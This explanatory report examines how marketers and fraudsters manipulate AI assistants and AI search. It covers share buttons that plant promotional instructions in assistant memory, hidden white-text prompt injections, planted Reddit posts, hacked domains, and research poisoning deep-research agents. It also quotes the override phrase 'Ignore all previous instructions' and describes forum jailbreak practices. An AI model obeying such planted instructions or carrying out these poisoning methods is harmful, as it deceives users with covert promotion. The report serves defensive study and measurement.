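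### How Microsoft found the buttons

In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), Noam Kochavi says Microsoft's security researchers found the buttons while searching for emailed links that open an assistant and send it to a malicious website. The team examined links to AI assistants that carried a prefilled request containing a second web address. Many were harmless. One request, from what looked like a legitimate education service, stood out because it contained the word "remember". The team visited the site, found buttons for all the major assistants, and widened its search accordingly.

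Their signature combined a link to an assistant, a prefilled request, and words about memory or trust. Microsoft has published search rules that let other companies look for it. In 60 days of links from email traffic, the team found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in more than a dozen industries including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to put complete advertising copy into the assistant's memory.

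A search for well-known attack phrases would probably have missed most of this. In the announcement, Berry warns users not to write "Ignore all previous instructions", saying that AI platforms detect and disregard it. Khodayari and colleagues searched web pages for that phrase and similar ones, so their survey cannot be used to estimate how common the buttons are.

Microsoft traced the technique to the citemet library. Search Engine Journal, a trade news site, reports that Microsoft also named a link generator called AI Share URL Creator. Microsoft argues that ready-made tools explain the technique's rapid spread, and the wording of the prompts gives this some support. In one of Microsoft's examples, a health service asks for "key insights" and for the AI tool to remember its site as a "citation source". Both phrases are in Berry's sample request. Another example, for a financial blog, contains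 "go-to source" and "in future conversations", which are also in Yesilyurt's post. Two companies are unlikely to have chosen those phrases by chance.

The wording cannot show how the phrases reached the companies, though. Each company might have installed the library, copied the blog post, or hired an agency that had done either. Microsoft removed the companies' names, so outsiders cannot check whether any of the buttons were online before 10 November. If many were, the library can't have been the main cause.

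The 226 days in the table run to the publication of Microsoft's report, and the researchers must have seen the buttons earlier. Microsoft gives no dates for its 60 days of email, but if they ended on the very day of the report, they began on 12 December 2025. Even that latest possible start is only

226 − 60 = 166 days

after the blog post. So the lag between publication and the first sighting in Microsoft's data could be shorter than five and a half months, or somewhat longer if the first example turned up late in the period. The company could settle this by publishing the date of the earliest link.

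Giorgio Severi, who works on Microsoft's AI red team, says in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that the team had known for some time that memory was open to attack, but he had expected people to take much longer to exploit it for money. Anyone reading SEO blogs in July 2025 could have seen that marketers were already trying. That is a good reason to watch open trade channels, which takes few resources, though the argument benefits from hindsight. SEO blogs publish growth hacks all the time, and nothing in the first post showed that this one would catch on, although the plugin that followed three days later was a better warning.

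### What the buttons achieved

The number and variety of Microsoft's examples are not enough to establish its conclusion that the technique is already widespread. Microsoft counts 31 companies but gives no total to compare them with, such as the number of companies whose links the team examined. Links in email also over-represent businesses that send a lot of mail, and they miss any button that exists only on a web page. To learn how common the buttons are on the web, someone would have to search a large sample of pages for the same signature.

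It is also unclear how often the buttons changed what an assistant recommended. Yesilyurt's post includes screenshots of visits arriving from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, but those visitors could have followed links in ordinary summaries that didn't draw on the assistant's memory. Microsoft illustrated, with an invented website, how an assistant can store the instruction, but an assistant may store it and still recommend the same products. Microsoft also says the effect differed between assistants and changed over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot.

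A better test would use two groups of new accounts. The tester would click the button in only one group, then later ask for recommendations on the topic from both. If the site came up in 12 of 100 answers in the group with the click and 11 of 100 in the other (invented figures), the stored memory would be having very little effect. Neither Yesilyurt nor Microsoft reports such a comparison.

### Optimisation or poisoning

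Yesilyurt regards the buttons as the next stage of SEO. Yesilyurt argues that marketers have always studied how search engines choose pages and shaped their sites accordingly, and that AI assistants now make some of those choices. On this view, every indexed website already feeds these systems, so a site that adds the buttons only influences how an assistant encounters its content. Yesilyurt's answer in the post to whether this is gaming the system is "yes… and no". Berry adds that the buttons give visitors a useful summary, which ordinary share buttons do not.

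Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning and compares it to adware, unwanted software that keeps showing ads. It objects that the instruction stays with the user, who never clearly agreed to it, and continues to promote one company. Microsoft's examples of harm, such as a business owner who asks about investing in cryptocurrency and receives slanted advice, are hypothetical, but they illustrate why the same trick matters more on a finance site than on a recipe blog.

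The disagreement is largely about what the visitor knows. A careful visitor can find the instruction in the link and in the assistant's input box, but few people will read it closely when the button has offered them a summary. A site that labels its button this way is getting the assistant to favour it without the user's knowledge, which counts as bending the tool. The case is weaker against some of the buttons that Search Engine Land describes on food, lifestyle and travel blogs, because they are labelled "Remember this site". A button that only requests a summary is ordinary marketing. An analyst should save both the label and the request, because both are needed to classify the button.

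A reply to Microsoft came within three days. de Wet (2026), in *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, reports that the "prompt engineer behind CiteMET" never intended the word "remember" to be coercive. That description fits Yesilyurt, who devised the method, better than Berry, who packaged it. The reply is about intention and doesn't address Microsoft's complaint about consent. Yesilyurt's post now tells readers to treat the method as a "measurable answer engine optimization tactic, not a hack", but its title still calls it a growth hack.

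In February, Search Engine Journal said it was unclear whether AI platforms would treat the buttons as a violation or leave them as a grey area. After Microsoft's report, Search Engine Land found that hundreds of bloggers had begun experimenting with AI buttons without waiting for an answer, helped by plugins from Feast, Hubbub and Shareaholic. It also found that some SEO practitioners had started to describe the buttons as a form of prompt injection.

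## Attempts to influence what AI search recommends

An AI share button has no effect until a visitor clicks it, but most attempts to influence an assistant need no click because marketers work on web pages that the assistant will find on its own.

### How an assistant chooses its sources

When someone asks an AI assistant with web search for the best budget tent, the software usually turns the question into one or more search queries and sends them to a search engine. The software then ranks the pages that come back and passes text from some of them to a language model. That text may be the whole page or only the short extract that a search engine shows under each link. The model then writes an answer and links to some of its sources.

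Providers disclose little about how they select pages, so researchers have to infer it from the links the tools cite. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten AI search tools in March 2026 and recorded 17,211 citations. DeepSeek's 20 most-cited sites accounted for 20.5% of its citations, while Baidu's assistant Wenxin drew 70.8% from its own top 20. The most-cited site was Reddit for Google AI and Grok, YouTube for Perplexity, and Wikipedia for ChatGPT.

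Many of these favoured sites let anyone publish, so marketers can try to influence AI search by posting on them. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 of these sites, and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to both. Reddit was harder because its forums may require a record of well-received posts and often delete unwelcome ones.

Choosing the right site may matter more than posting a lot. The researchers wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known places and put one of each pair on a site that AI tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site showed up first every time. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts before any tool picked one up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week.

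Harold Triedman, a researcher at Cornell Tech, told 404 Media that a snippet has an especially strong influence on a language model when its wording closely resembles the question. A marketer who knows what customers ask can therefore write a post that repeats the wording of those questions.

A citation is not a recommendation, though. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of GEO research, notes that an assistant may cite a page without using it, or paraphrase a page without linking to it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) includes a test in which non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival, appeared under an unfamiliar new name. The models cited the material in five of nine trials but never used it. A seller's screenshot of a link to a client's page is therefore weak evidence that the assistant recommended the client.

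### Ordinary GEO, disguised promotion and hidden instructions

A small company that makes hiking boots could publish a page that clearly lists the boots' weight, price and sizes, and ask its real customers for reviews. This is ordinary GEO, and it probably helps the assistant's users as well as the company.

The company could also use disguised promotion by having an employee pose as a customer on a hiking forum and praise the boots. The assistant works as its provider intended, but some of the evidence it relies on is deceptive.

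The company could also put white text on a white background, telling any AI system that reads the page to rank the company's boots first. This hidden instruction is a form of prompt injection, and it works only if the model obeys it. *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* (Virji, 2026), an article for marketers, lists hidden instructions as part of a "black-hat playbook".

Disguised promotion and hidden instructions both count as planted text in the classification used earlier, but they call for different defences. A developer can train a model to ignore commands in web pages, but that training doesn't help against a fake customer review, because the review contains no command.

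### Peptide sellers on Reddit

In late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell some of them as grey-market treatments. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the moderators as writing, "Companies are using us for AEO" (answer engine optimization). They also blamed growing interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written posts. Members could still discuss both subjects in weekly threads, according to TechSpot.

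A moderator later gave a reporter an example, which appears in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. Once the thread had comments, the poster added a link to the app, saying people kept asking about it. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

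Moderators see far more of this material than outsiders do, so their account is good evidence that disguised promotion was a serious nuisance. It is weaker evidence that the promoters were trying to influence chatbots, since a thread like this one could sell an app to human readers anyway. Neither report includes a chatbot answer that changed because of the posts. However, 404 Media reports that companies such as RedRover openly advertise that they place brands on Reddit to change AI search results. This evidence comes from open trade channels and the affected forum, so it does not show whether paid communities teach the method.

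### Gambling pages on hacked and expired sites

James Brockbank, an SEO specialist and managing director of Digitaloft, traced the sources of ChatGPT's answers. Search Engine Journal's undated summary of his work, *ChatGPT Recommendations Potentially Influenced By Hacked Sites*, describes gambling recommendations that led back to the website of a Californian domestic violence lawyer. Someone had apparently broken into the site and added a list of online slot machines. Brockbank found similar pages on the sites of a summer camp and a United Nations youth coalition.

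Other recommendations came from expired domains, web addresses whose owners had let them lapse. One had belonged to a British arts charity before a new owner turned it into a gambling site. It still had links from more than 9,000 sites, including the BBC and CNN.

Unlike the Reddit reports, these cases show manipulated pages reaching real answers. They do not show how often this happens, because Brockbank ran his own informal tests and did not sample ChatGPT's answers systematically. He says there is "no question" that ChatGPT cited the charity site because of its authority, but he also thinks ChatGPT is more likely to cite recent pages, and his tests did not separate the two effects. Separating them would require publishing the same list on the same day on an old, well-linked domain and a new one.

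### A thirteen-word advert in a simulation

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured the effect of a very short advert on three openly available research programs, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which run many searches and then write a report. They gave the programs 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a broadband contract.

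For each topic, the researchers found the user-written page that a program retrieved most often, typically a Reddit thread. They then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending something that does not exist, without posting anything on Reddit itself. An advert for Sol Azteca, a made-up Mexican restaurant in Austin, led Co-STORM to describe the restaurant as "highly recommended".

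The paper's best-known result is that 38–51% of reports mentioned the invented product, but this covers only the runs in which the program retrieved the altered page. With Co-STORM, that happened in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of those produced a mention. Over all runs, the rate was

0.606 × 0.506 = 31%.

For the three programs together, the overall rates ran from 22% to 37%. That is still a lot for one sentence.

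However, the main experiment gave the advertiser a considerable advantage. The researchers put the advert into the search engine's short extract, where its 13 words were about half as long as the original text. A real commenter cannot choose which words a search engine will show. In a more realistic version, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, altering up to three pages on each topic, and the overall rates were 18–31%.

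Both versions assume that moderators leave the comment up and that the search engine picks it up, which may be the hardest parts for a marketer. But placing the text last in the thread put it at a disadvantage, since a popular comment would sit higher. All three programs used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so current assistants may respond differently.

The results varied widely by subject. When the programs retrieved the advert, 45–100% of reports on alternatives to a roadside assistance club mentioned the fake service, compared with 0–30% for a fake cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that models respond more cautiously to an unknown coin. After hearing about r/biohackers, they also tested 460 questions about supplements and related drugs, and Co-STORM named a nonexistent compound in 46 of its reports (10%).

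Zhang and colleagues considered it unethical to put false adverts on the live web, so they did not attack commercial assistants and only counted the sources those assistants cited. User-written pages supplied 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI's equivalent. A technique that relies on such pages may therefore work on one product but have few chances to affect another.

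### Planted articles on the live web

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles on nine live websites, using harmless subjects: an invented technical concept, an opinion about a technology debate, and an invented product. They included distinctive phrases and figures that they could recognise later. For a week, they asked the ten tools five questions a day on each topic.

| Topic | Tools that cited an article (of 10) | English-language tools that did (of 4) | Later answers citing an article | Later answers repeating a planted detail |
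|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 4 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 | 1 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 | 0 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages cover only the tools that cited an article at least once, starting on the day each tool first cited one. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

The concept may have done well partly because nobody else had written about it, so a tool that searched for it could find only the planted articles, if anything. The product was also fictitious, but the questions about it were requests for comparisons and buying advice, which a tool could answer using real products. None of the four English-language tools, ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity, cited the product. The researchers warn that the topics differed in several ways at once, so they cannot tell from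 the experiment which difference mattered.

They then tried ten more invented subjects, including foods, places and entertainment, with three posts on each. For nine of the subjects, at least one tool cited a post or repeated a detail from one during the week. Across all ten, 32.4% of answers contained a citation. This makes the first result look less like a fluke. But because these subjects were also new to the web, the experiments are much better evidence that a marketer can influence answers where there is no competing content than that one can displace established competitors.

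Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who made up a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. This one example shows that such manipulation is possible, but not how many attempts it would usually take.

After 11 days, Liu and colleagues deleted their 27 articles. Citations fell, but ByteDance's assistant Doubao was still citing the invented concept four days later, so a provider cannot assume that a false claim will disappear from its answers as soon as the source page is deleted.

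### What buyers of placement receive

Companies already sell this kind of publishing. Liu and colleagues found 13 that advertised GEO services, five aimed at English-speaking markets and eight at China. Among those that disclosed prices, the English-market sellers had starting prices of $29 to $2,500 a month, and the Chinese sellers charged from $280 a year to $1,130 a month. Many offered to write content or monitor what assistants said about a brand, both of which would be ordinary marketing. The paper gives conflicting counts, three and six, of how many offered to spread posts across several sites.

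To see what a customer gets, the researchers bought a Chinese seller's cheapest option for $14. They posed as scientists who wanted attention for a new publication and supplied material about an invented imaging technique. The seller asked which AI tools they wanted to reach.

The payment went through at 18:16. By 18:44 the seller had put 13 posts on five Chinese sites, including the news portal Sohu and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, for a little over a dollar a post. At 19:44 Doubao cited one of the Sohu articles and repeated some of the invented terms. The accounts the seller used had previously posted about unrelated businesses, probably for other customers.

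The buyers received the posts and, within an hour, a citation in one assistant. But the seller faced no competition, because nobody else had ever mentioned the technique. A dentist in Shanghai who paid the same $14 would get 13 posts on a subject that thousands of pages already cover. The team made only this one purchase, so it is also weak evidence about the larger firms or about sellers in English-speaking markets. An AI developer could learn more by buying several packages for a harmless test brand in a crowded market, then comparing answers about that brand with answers about a similar one it hadn't promoted.

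### How common hidden instructions are

Although hidden instructions attract a good deal of attention, they appear to be rare. Khodayari and colleagues, whose search for known phrases was described earlier, found instructions to AI systems on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion web addresses they took from the public archive:

9,676 ÷ 1,200 million = about 8 pages per million.

Only 1,040 of the 15,387 instructions the team confirmed (7%) promoted a product or content. A broader category of attempts to improve a reputation, which also includes demands for citations or good reviews, made up 10%. An instruction can have more than one label. More often, site owners were trying to make AI systems produce nonsense, stop them from reusing content, or expose bots. The promotional instructions came from only 35 hosts, so a handful of site owners could account for most of them.

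The true numbers must be higher, since the search could find only phrases on its list. But most of the instructions probably have little effect. The team ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models reading plain text followed the instructions at most 8% of the time, and the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved.

These figures are much lower than those for planted adverts and articles. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but a marketer would have good reason to pose as a customer rather than hide a command. A developer that tests only for prompt injection would miss the more promising method.

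### Google's policy and why it is hard to enforce

Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that by late June 2026 Google had extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results. Google has a legal as well as a reputational interest in preventing such manipulation. According to 404 Media, a German court has ruled that the company can be liable for what its AI summaries contain.

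The change gives Google a stated reason to act against pages that SEO practitioners might have defended as clever optimisation, but it applies only to Google's own search. A company that Google catches can keep trying to influence ChatGPT, and the planted comment can stay on Reddit.

The comment is hard to recognise. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 extracts containing their adverts with 300 ordinary ones, using three statistical measures of how natural the text looked. Given one extract of each kind, the best measure would have identified the one with the advert about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The adverts also read more smoothly than real people's comments, so a filter that removed odd-looking text would mostly have removed real comments. Asking another AI model to judge every extract might work better, but the researchers did not test how accurate this would be,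 and it would have required 33–61% more model calls.

Google could ignore user-written pages altogether. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Co-STORM, an automated score for the quality of its reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But the researchers doubt that the score captures what readers lose. For example, a forum may be the only place to find out whether a tent leaks after two years.

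It is also hard to decide whom to penalise for a planted comment, because the page belongs to Reddit, the account has a made-up name, and the company that benefits can deny any involvement. If Google penalised every brand that appeared in a planted comment, companies could plant comments about their rivals to get them penalised.

Patterns across many posts offer a better chance of detecting a paid campaign than a single page does. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that suddenly change subject, near-identical posts on different sites, and groups of posts published within minutes of one another. Nobody has yet measured how often honest press campaigns show the same signs. The researchers say that a page alone cannot prove that someone paid for it. That proof can come from a practitioner community, if a member describes the campaign there.

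Reddit says it has been removing manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human runs them. Its spokesperson told 404 Media that attempts to gain visibility in chatbots can backfire when users notice them. Clumsy posts may provoke that backlash, but it offers little protection against posts that nobody notices.

### Is this normal marketing?

The trade defends these techniques as the next stage of SEO, as Yesilyurt did with the share buttons. Brockbank says genuine press coverage and places in honest "best of" lists can help a business in AI answers, but he rejects the use of hacked sites and of expired domains rebuilt only to fool a model. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), a paper on rewriting pages so AI search will cite them, presents GEO as a way to make good material easier to find. Its rewriting instructions forbid invented quotations, invented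 sources and unverifiable figures.

These limits are sensible, but they leave out a common case. An employee who poses as a customer on a hiking forum may say nothing false about the boots and may not use a hacked site. The employee still deceives readers about who is speaking, so they don't discount the praise as they would if they knew it came from the seller.

A more useful test is whether the user could recognise the promotion by opening the page that the assistant cites. The boot company's product page passes because its address shows whose it is. The employee's forum post fails, as does a paid article that looks like independent news. Hidden instructions also fail, since the reader cannot see them. The lawyer's website with its list of slot machines is an odd case. It is still manipulation, but a user who opened it would realise at once that something was wrong, while a reader of the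 peptide thread may not.

The test needs care with sponsored articles. Suppose a magazine clearly labels an article as paid for by the boot company, and an assistant then repeats the article's praise without the label. The company and the magazine disclosed the payment, but the assistant left it out of its answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on the risks of GEO, calls for governance to target disclosure, and in this case the AI provider has to carry the label over into the answer.

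## What forum evidence shows that laboratory red-teaming misses

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make an AI model misbehave, usually before its release. A tester might try to get a new model to write fake reviews. If the model writes them, the developer knows that somebody could misuse it this way, but not who would bother, how much effort they would need, how often they would do it or whether it would be profitable. Developers can find some of the answers on forums where people who do this for money discuss what works.

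### What a red-team result measures

Testers often sum up their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives a forbidden answer. Suppose they have two jailbreaks (the figures are invented). One works in 90% of attempts, but an expert needs a day to prepare each attempt. The other works in only 10% of attempts and takes a minute. Going by the success rates, the slow jailbreak looks nine times as dangerous. Yet someone using the quick one would need on average only

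1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 attempts,

or about ten minutes for each answer, and any spammer would choose it.

Red-teaming exercises also tend to end as soon as the model produces harmful content, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring how much AI increases people's ability to do harm. Testers therefore don't learn whether anyone could use the content. They also rarely check what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search, so they can't tell how much the model adds. For example, a model that writes a phishing email adds little for a criminal who already has many of them.

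*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly criticizes testers for concentrating on the model and neglecting the applications people build around it. The operators of AkiraBot, the spam program described earlier, asked for friendly sales messages, and a tester who saw only those requests would have had nothing to report. Testers may also lack the right experience. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) lists limited expertise and participation among the problems of red-teaming, and a tester who has never tried to make money from a website may not think of what an SEO practitioner would try.

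Hughes and colleagues call laboratory jailbreaking "a poor guide to actual adoption pathways". They compare it to Rowhammer, a way of corrupting a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Researchers have shown that Rowhammer works, but criminals hardly use it. Researchers in a well-equipped laboratory can do many things that are too much trouble for someone trying to earn a few hundred dollars.

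### How the Cambridge researchers read the forums

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. They found 808,526 threads containing words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". Most were older than ChatGPT, and the team kept the 97,895 that began between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

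There were too many threads to read, so a program sorted them into 122 topics by similarity of wording. The researchers picked out the 11 topics about AI and counted the threads in each by month. These counts are rough because the program leaves out threads that resemble too few others. The team could check this on one site using six boards devoted to AI, where the program had left out 43.7% of the threads.

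Two researchers then read a smaller sample closely. They drew 300 threads at random, spread over time and across forums, and another 300 spread across the topics. A language model running on the team's own computers picked out 2,603 more that seemed to be about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting an AI model write it. Together that made

300 + 300 + 2,603 = 3,203 threads,

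so about 81% of the close reading came from threads chosen for one subject. The researchers found that those threads alone would have been badly misleading, because coding with AI was much less common than other uses. It would be a mistake to treat shares of the 3,203 as shares of what forum members do. One of the two also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The team later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read a new sample of 575. If they selected threads the same way both times, the extra seven months added about 77,400 threads, or 11,000 a month, compared with about 2,600 a month before. The paper doesn't explain the increase, which may reflect a surge of interest in AI or the addition of new forums to the collection.

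All of this evidence comes from cybercrime forums and none from paid marketing groups, but the two are more alike than they sound. Hughes and colleagues note that people on the fraud boards now talk less about hacking than about traffic, conversions and advertising strategy.

### Where forum members use AI

People on these forums used AI mainly for get-rich-quick schemes, passive income and low-level fraud. Such schemes earn very little from each page, account or victim, so people had to automate them long before ChatGPT. From 2024, owners of ad-funded websites complained that their income was falling. They blamed chatbots, which people were consulting instead of Google, and the AI summaries that Google had put above its search results. Many responded by using AI to publish more. If a page's income falls from $1 a month to 50 cents, its owner needs twice as many pages to earn the same amount,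 and the extra pages compete with everyone else's.

The work was less automatic than the sales pages of paid communities suggest. One member never let ChatGPT write a whole post. Hoping to avoid Google's penalties, they wrote a paragraph themselves and had the model expand it. People running social media bots introduced automated posts slowly and did much of the work by hand to avoid bans. When others grew excited about AI-generated influencers, one member offered to bet that 4,995 out of 5,000 people who copied the idea would fail.

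Some members were also experimenting with GEO. One said that more than 30% of ChatGPT's sources for questions about a certain niche were theirs, mainly short YouTube videos, but that this had not yet brought any visitors. This is a single unchecked claim, but it gives a reason to ask whether a citation is worth anything to the business that gets it, which sellers of GEO services seldom do.

Forum members also described effects that no test of a model would have revealed. Romance scammers complained that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead of scammers, and that everyone else had become more suspicious of anything that looked automated. Some had moved towards having fewer, more personal conversations and charging more for them.

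AI made much less difference to hacking. Beginners could already get ready-made scripts from the forums, and most found AI coding tools less useful than those scripts. Members who could already program saved some time on routine work. The researchers could see what people used before and whether the model was an improvement, a comparison that red-team reports usually lack.

From January 2026, forum members took up Claude in large numbers for ordinary programming, as legitimate developers were doing, although novices still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. Discussion of phone farms, racks of real handsets that make bots look like separate people, also grew. Many members announced that they had built a product with AI and then complained that they could not make money from it. The headline of the University of Edinburgh's press summary of the research, *AI fails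 to make inroads with cybercriminals*, fits the 2025 findings better than the 2026 ones.

### Why mainstream tools beat "dark AI"

"Dark AI" is the forums' name for chatbots sold as free of guardrails and built for crime. Sancho and Ciancaglini described the first wave in *Hype vs. Reality*, written for the security company Trend Micro. WormGPT went on sale in June 2023 for €100 a month and closed on 8 August, which its author blamed on bad publicity. FraudGPT, DarkBARD and others followed at $90 to $110 a month. The two researchers thought WormGPT was probably a real custom model, but they found no proof that the others worked. They suspected that most just passed each request to ChatGPT or Google's Bard with a jailbreak attached. One buyer of the $10 Evil-GPT reported that it needed an OpenAI key to run.

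Hughes and colleagues found much the same over the following years. Forum members asked for free access to dark AI products and speculated about them at length, but hardly anyone described using one for anything useful. The developers of one well-known product eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Discussion of dark AI has fallen since early 2024, and most of the talk is now about jailbreaking mainstream models.

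Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) reached a similar conclusion from different data in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*. With help from the security company Flare Systems, they studied 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025. Sixty-one threads discussed legal AI tools, and ChatGPT came up in 32 of them. Fifty threads discussed criminal products and named 27 in total, but only six came up more than twice.

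The number of mentions doesn't show how many people use a tool, but the lack of reports of successful use is more telling here than it would be for most techniques. A member with a good private method has reason to keep quiet, while someone selling a chatbot for $100 a month wants satisfied customers to speak up. If dark AI worked well, the forums would probably be full of testimonials. A new product with a frightening name may just be a developer's own model behind someone else's web page.

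### Does less discussion mean success?

Threads about automating articles were most common soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined steadily until the end of 2025. Hughes and colleagues cautiously suggest that the decline may be a sign of success, with members comparing strategies while the problem was new and having less to ask once their methods worked.

The decline could have other explanations. Members may have tried AI articles, made no money and given up, which would fit their complaints about falling income. Those who did well may have moved to Telegram or a paid group, where the researchers could not follow them. Some of the decline might also come from the way the threads were sorted. None of the AI topics had more than 100 threads in a month, and if members began using new names for the same work, the program might have put their threads under another topic or left them out.

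*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial comparison from another forum, Dread, which is on the dark web. It covers 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities. Only 0.30% of them mentioned an AI product or a related term, and 62% of those mentions were in the hacking community. Posts there that mentioned AI drew no more replies than other posts. In communities about stolen payment cards, where AI seldom came up, a post that mentioned it typically drew eight comments, compared with four for other posts. The researchers conclude that AI was still a novelty to the card thieves but had become routine for the hackers.

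So a tool can become routine while people still mention it often, which is weak evidence against the idea that talk fades once a method works. But Sundriyal and colleagues counted every mention, whereas the Cambridge topic consisted of whole threads about producing articles. People can stop asking how to do something and still refer to it in passing for years. An analyst could use this difference between asking and mentioning to test the explanations. The table lists what to expect under each one.

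| Explanation | Threads asking how to do it | Passing mentions | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method became routine | Fall | Hold steady or rise | Members sell finished sites or writing services |
| The method stopped paying | Fall | Fall, after a wave of complaints | Members abandon their sites or switch schemes |
| Users moved to private groups | Fall | Fall | Experienced members go quiet, and invitations to other groups appear |

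Hughes and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so their reading is a plausible guess. More than one explanation may be true, since a method can work technically while its users earn less because everyone has adopted it and flooded the market.

The team also found almost no discussion of AI agents running the logistics of cybercrime, such as managing servers or cashing out. They take this as a sign that agents do not do this well, because otherwise someone would be selling the service or at least a guide to it. The argument is reasonable for anything that many forum members would buy, but weaker for a method that only a few skilled people could use, because they would gain little by selling it. Sundriyal and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting silence on Dread, where the communities about banks and money laundering mentioned AI only eight times. They could not tell whether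 criminals there had no use for AI, had not yet adopted it, or discussed it only in private.

### What short-lived jailbreaks reveal about guardrails

In 2023 forum members shared jailbreaks easily. From late 2024 they complained that new ones were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week, sometimes within days. By 2026 the methods had become more elaborate, and one required two different models and extra software. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that guardrails are useful even if people can bypass them, because the constant repairs make it hard to build a large business on a jailbreak.

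Some invented figures illustrate the effect. Suppose a member earns $300 a week from a scheme that takes ten hours, or $30 an hour. If the jailbreak behind it fails every week and finding another takes five hours, the member now earns

$300 ÷ 15 hours = $20 an hour.

If each jailbreak lasted ten weeks, searching for new ones would average only half an hour a week, and the member would still earn about $29 an hour. A red team that tested a jailbreak on the day it appeared would record the same model failure however long the jailbreak kept working.

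However, the complaints concern jailbreaks available on open forums, which AI companies can also read. A jailbreak that its inventor keeps private may last much longer, as some Discord users evidently hoped in 2023 when they asked others not to repost theirs. The forum evidence is therefore useful for studying the many people who depend on published methods, but nearly worthless for studying the few who write their own.

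Guardrails also push some people to other models. Many members turned to open models, which they can run on their own computers and no company can update to block them. These models were slower and less capable, and one member quoted by Dupont and colleagues said they would never reach even 1% of the power of commercial ones. Others recommended DeepSeek as more compliant, and several described Claude as hard to jailbreak. Dupont and colleagues did not try to verify these users' impressions. If they are right, a provider with strong guardrails may have moved some misuse to a competitor, which helps that provider more than it helps the public.

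Hughes and colleagues also point to forum members who charged others for images that mainstream tools refuse to make. In 2023 one service was producing fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each. The researchers reason that nobody would pay for something they could easily do themselves, so the guardrails must have been stopping ordinary users. They suggest tracking such prices over time to measure how well guardrails work. But a price of $1 also means that customers could get the images for very little money, even if the seller had to put some effort into getting around the guardrail. Prices can fall because of competition or cheaper computing as well, so a developer would need to know why a price fell before drawing any conclusion about its guardrails.

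None of this applies to bulk content, which the model writes without refusing. The evidence that guardrails work therefore covers only jailbreaks, and it gives developers no reason to think their guardrails limit bulk content.

### What reported cases add

Researchers can also learn about misuse by collecting publicly reported cases. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, examined 191 cases from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024. It divided the tactics into those that exploit what a model can do, such as impersonating someone or producing text in bulk, and those that attack the model itself, such as jailbreaking and prompt injection.

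Nearly nine in ten cases involved people using ordinary features of the tools, and most required little technical skill. The most common goals were swaying public opinion (27%), making money (21%) and fraud (18%). The people trying to make money often ran content farms, which produced cheap articles, books and product adverts for sites such as Amazon and Etsy. Marchal and colleagues point out that some of the newer uses were not openly malicious and did not clearly break the tools' rules. Hughes and colleagues later found much the same grey area on the forums.

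The news reports were a poor guide to jailbreaks. All four instances of jailbreaking in the DeepMind data were demonstrations by researchers, yet Shen and colleagues found 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted online during roughly the same period. Journalists write about faked videos of politicians but seldom about anonymous users who get past a filter. Marchal and colleagues recognised this bias and warned that jailbreaks might be happening without publicity.

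The later *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorts threats into nine domains, including misuse, and checks them against 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The most common problems were unreliable and biased outputs, and according to the paper, academic work often focuses too much on deliberate attacks. But a public incident database, like the news, leaves out jailbreaks that nobody notices.

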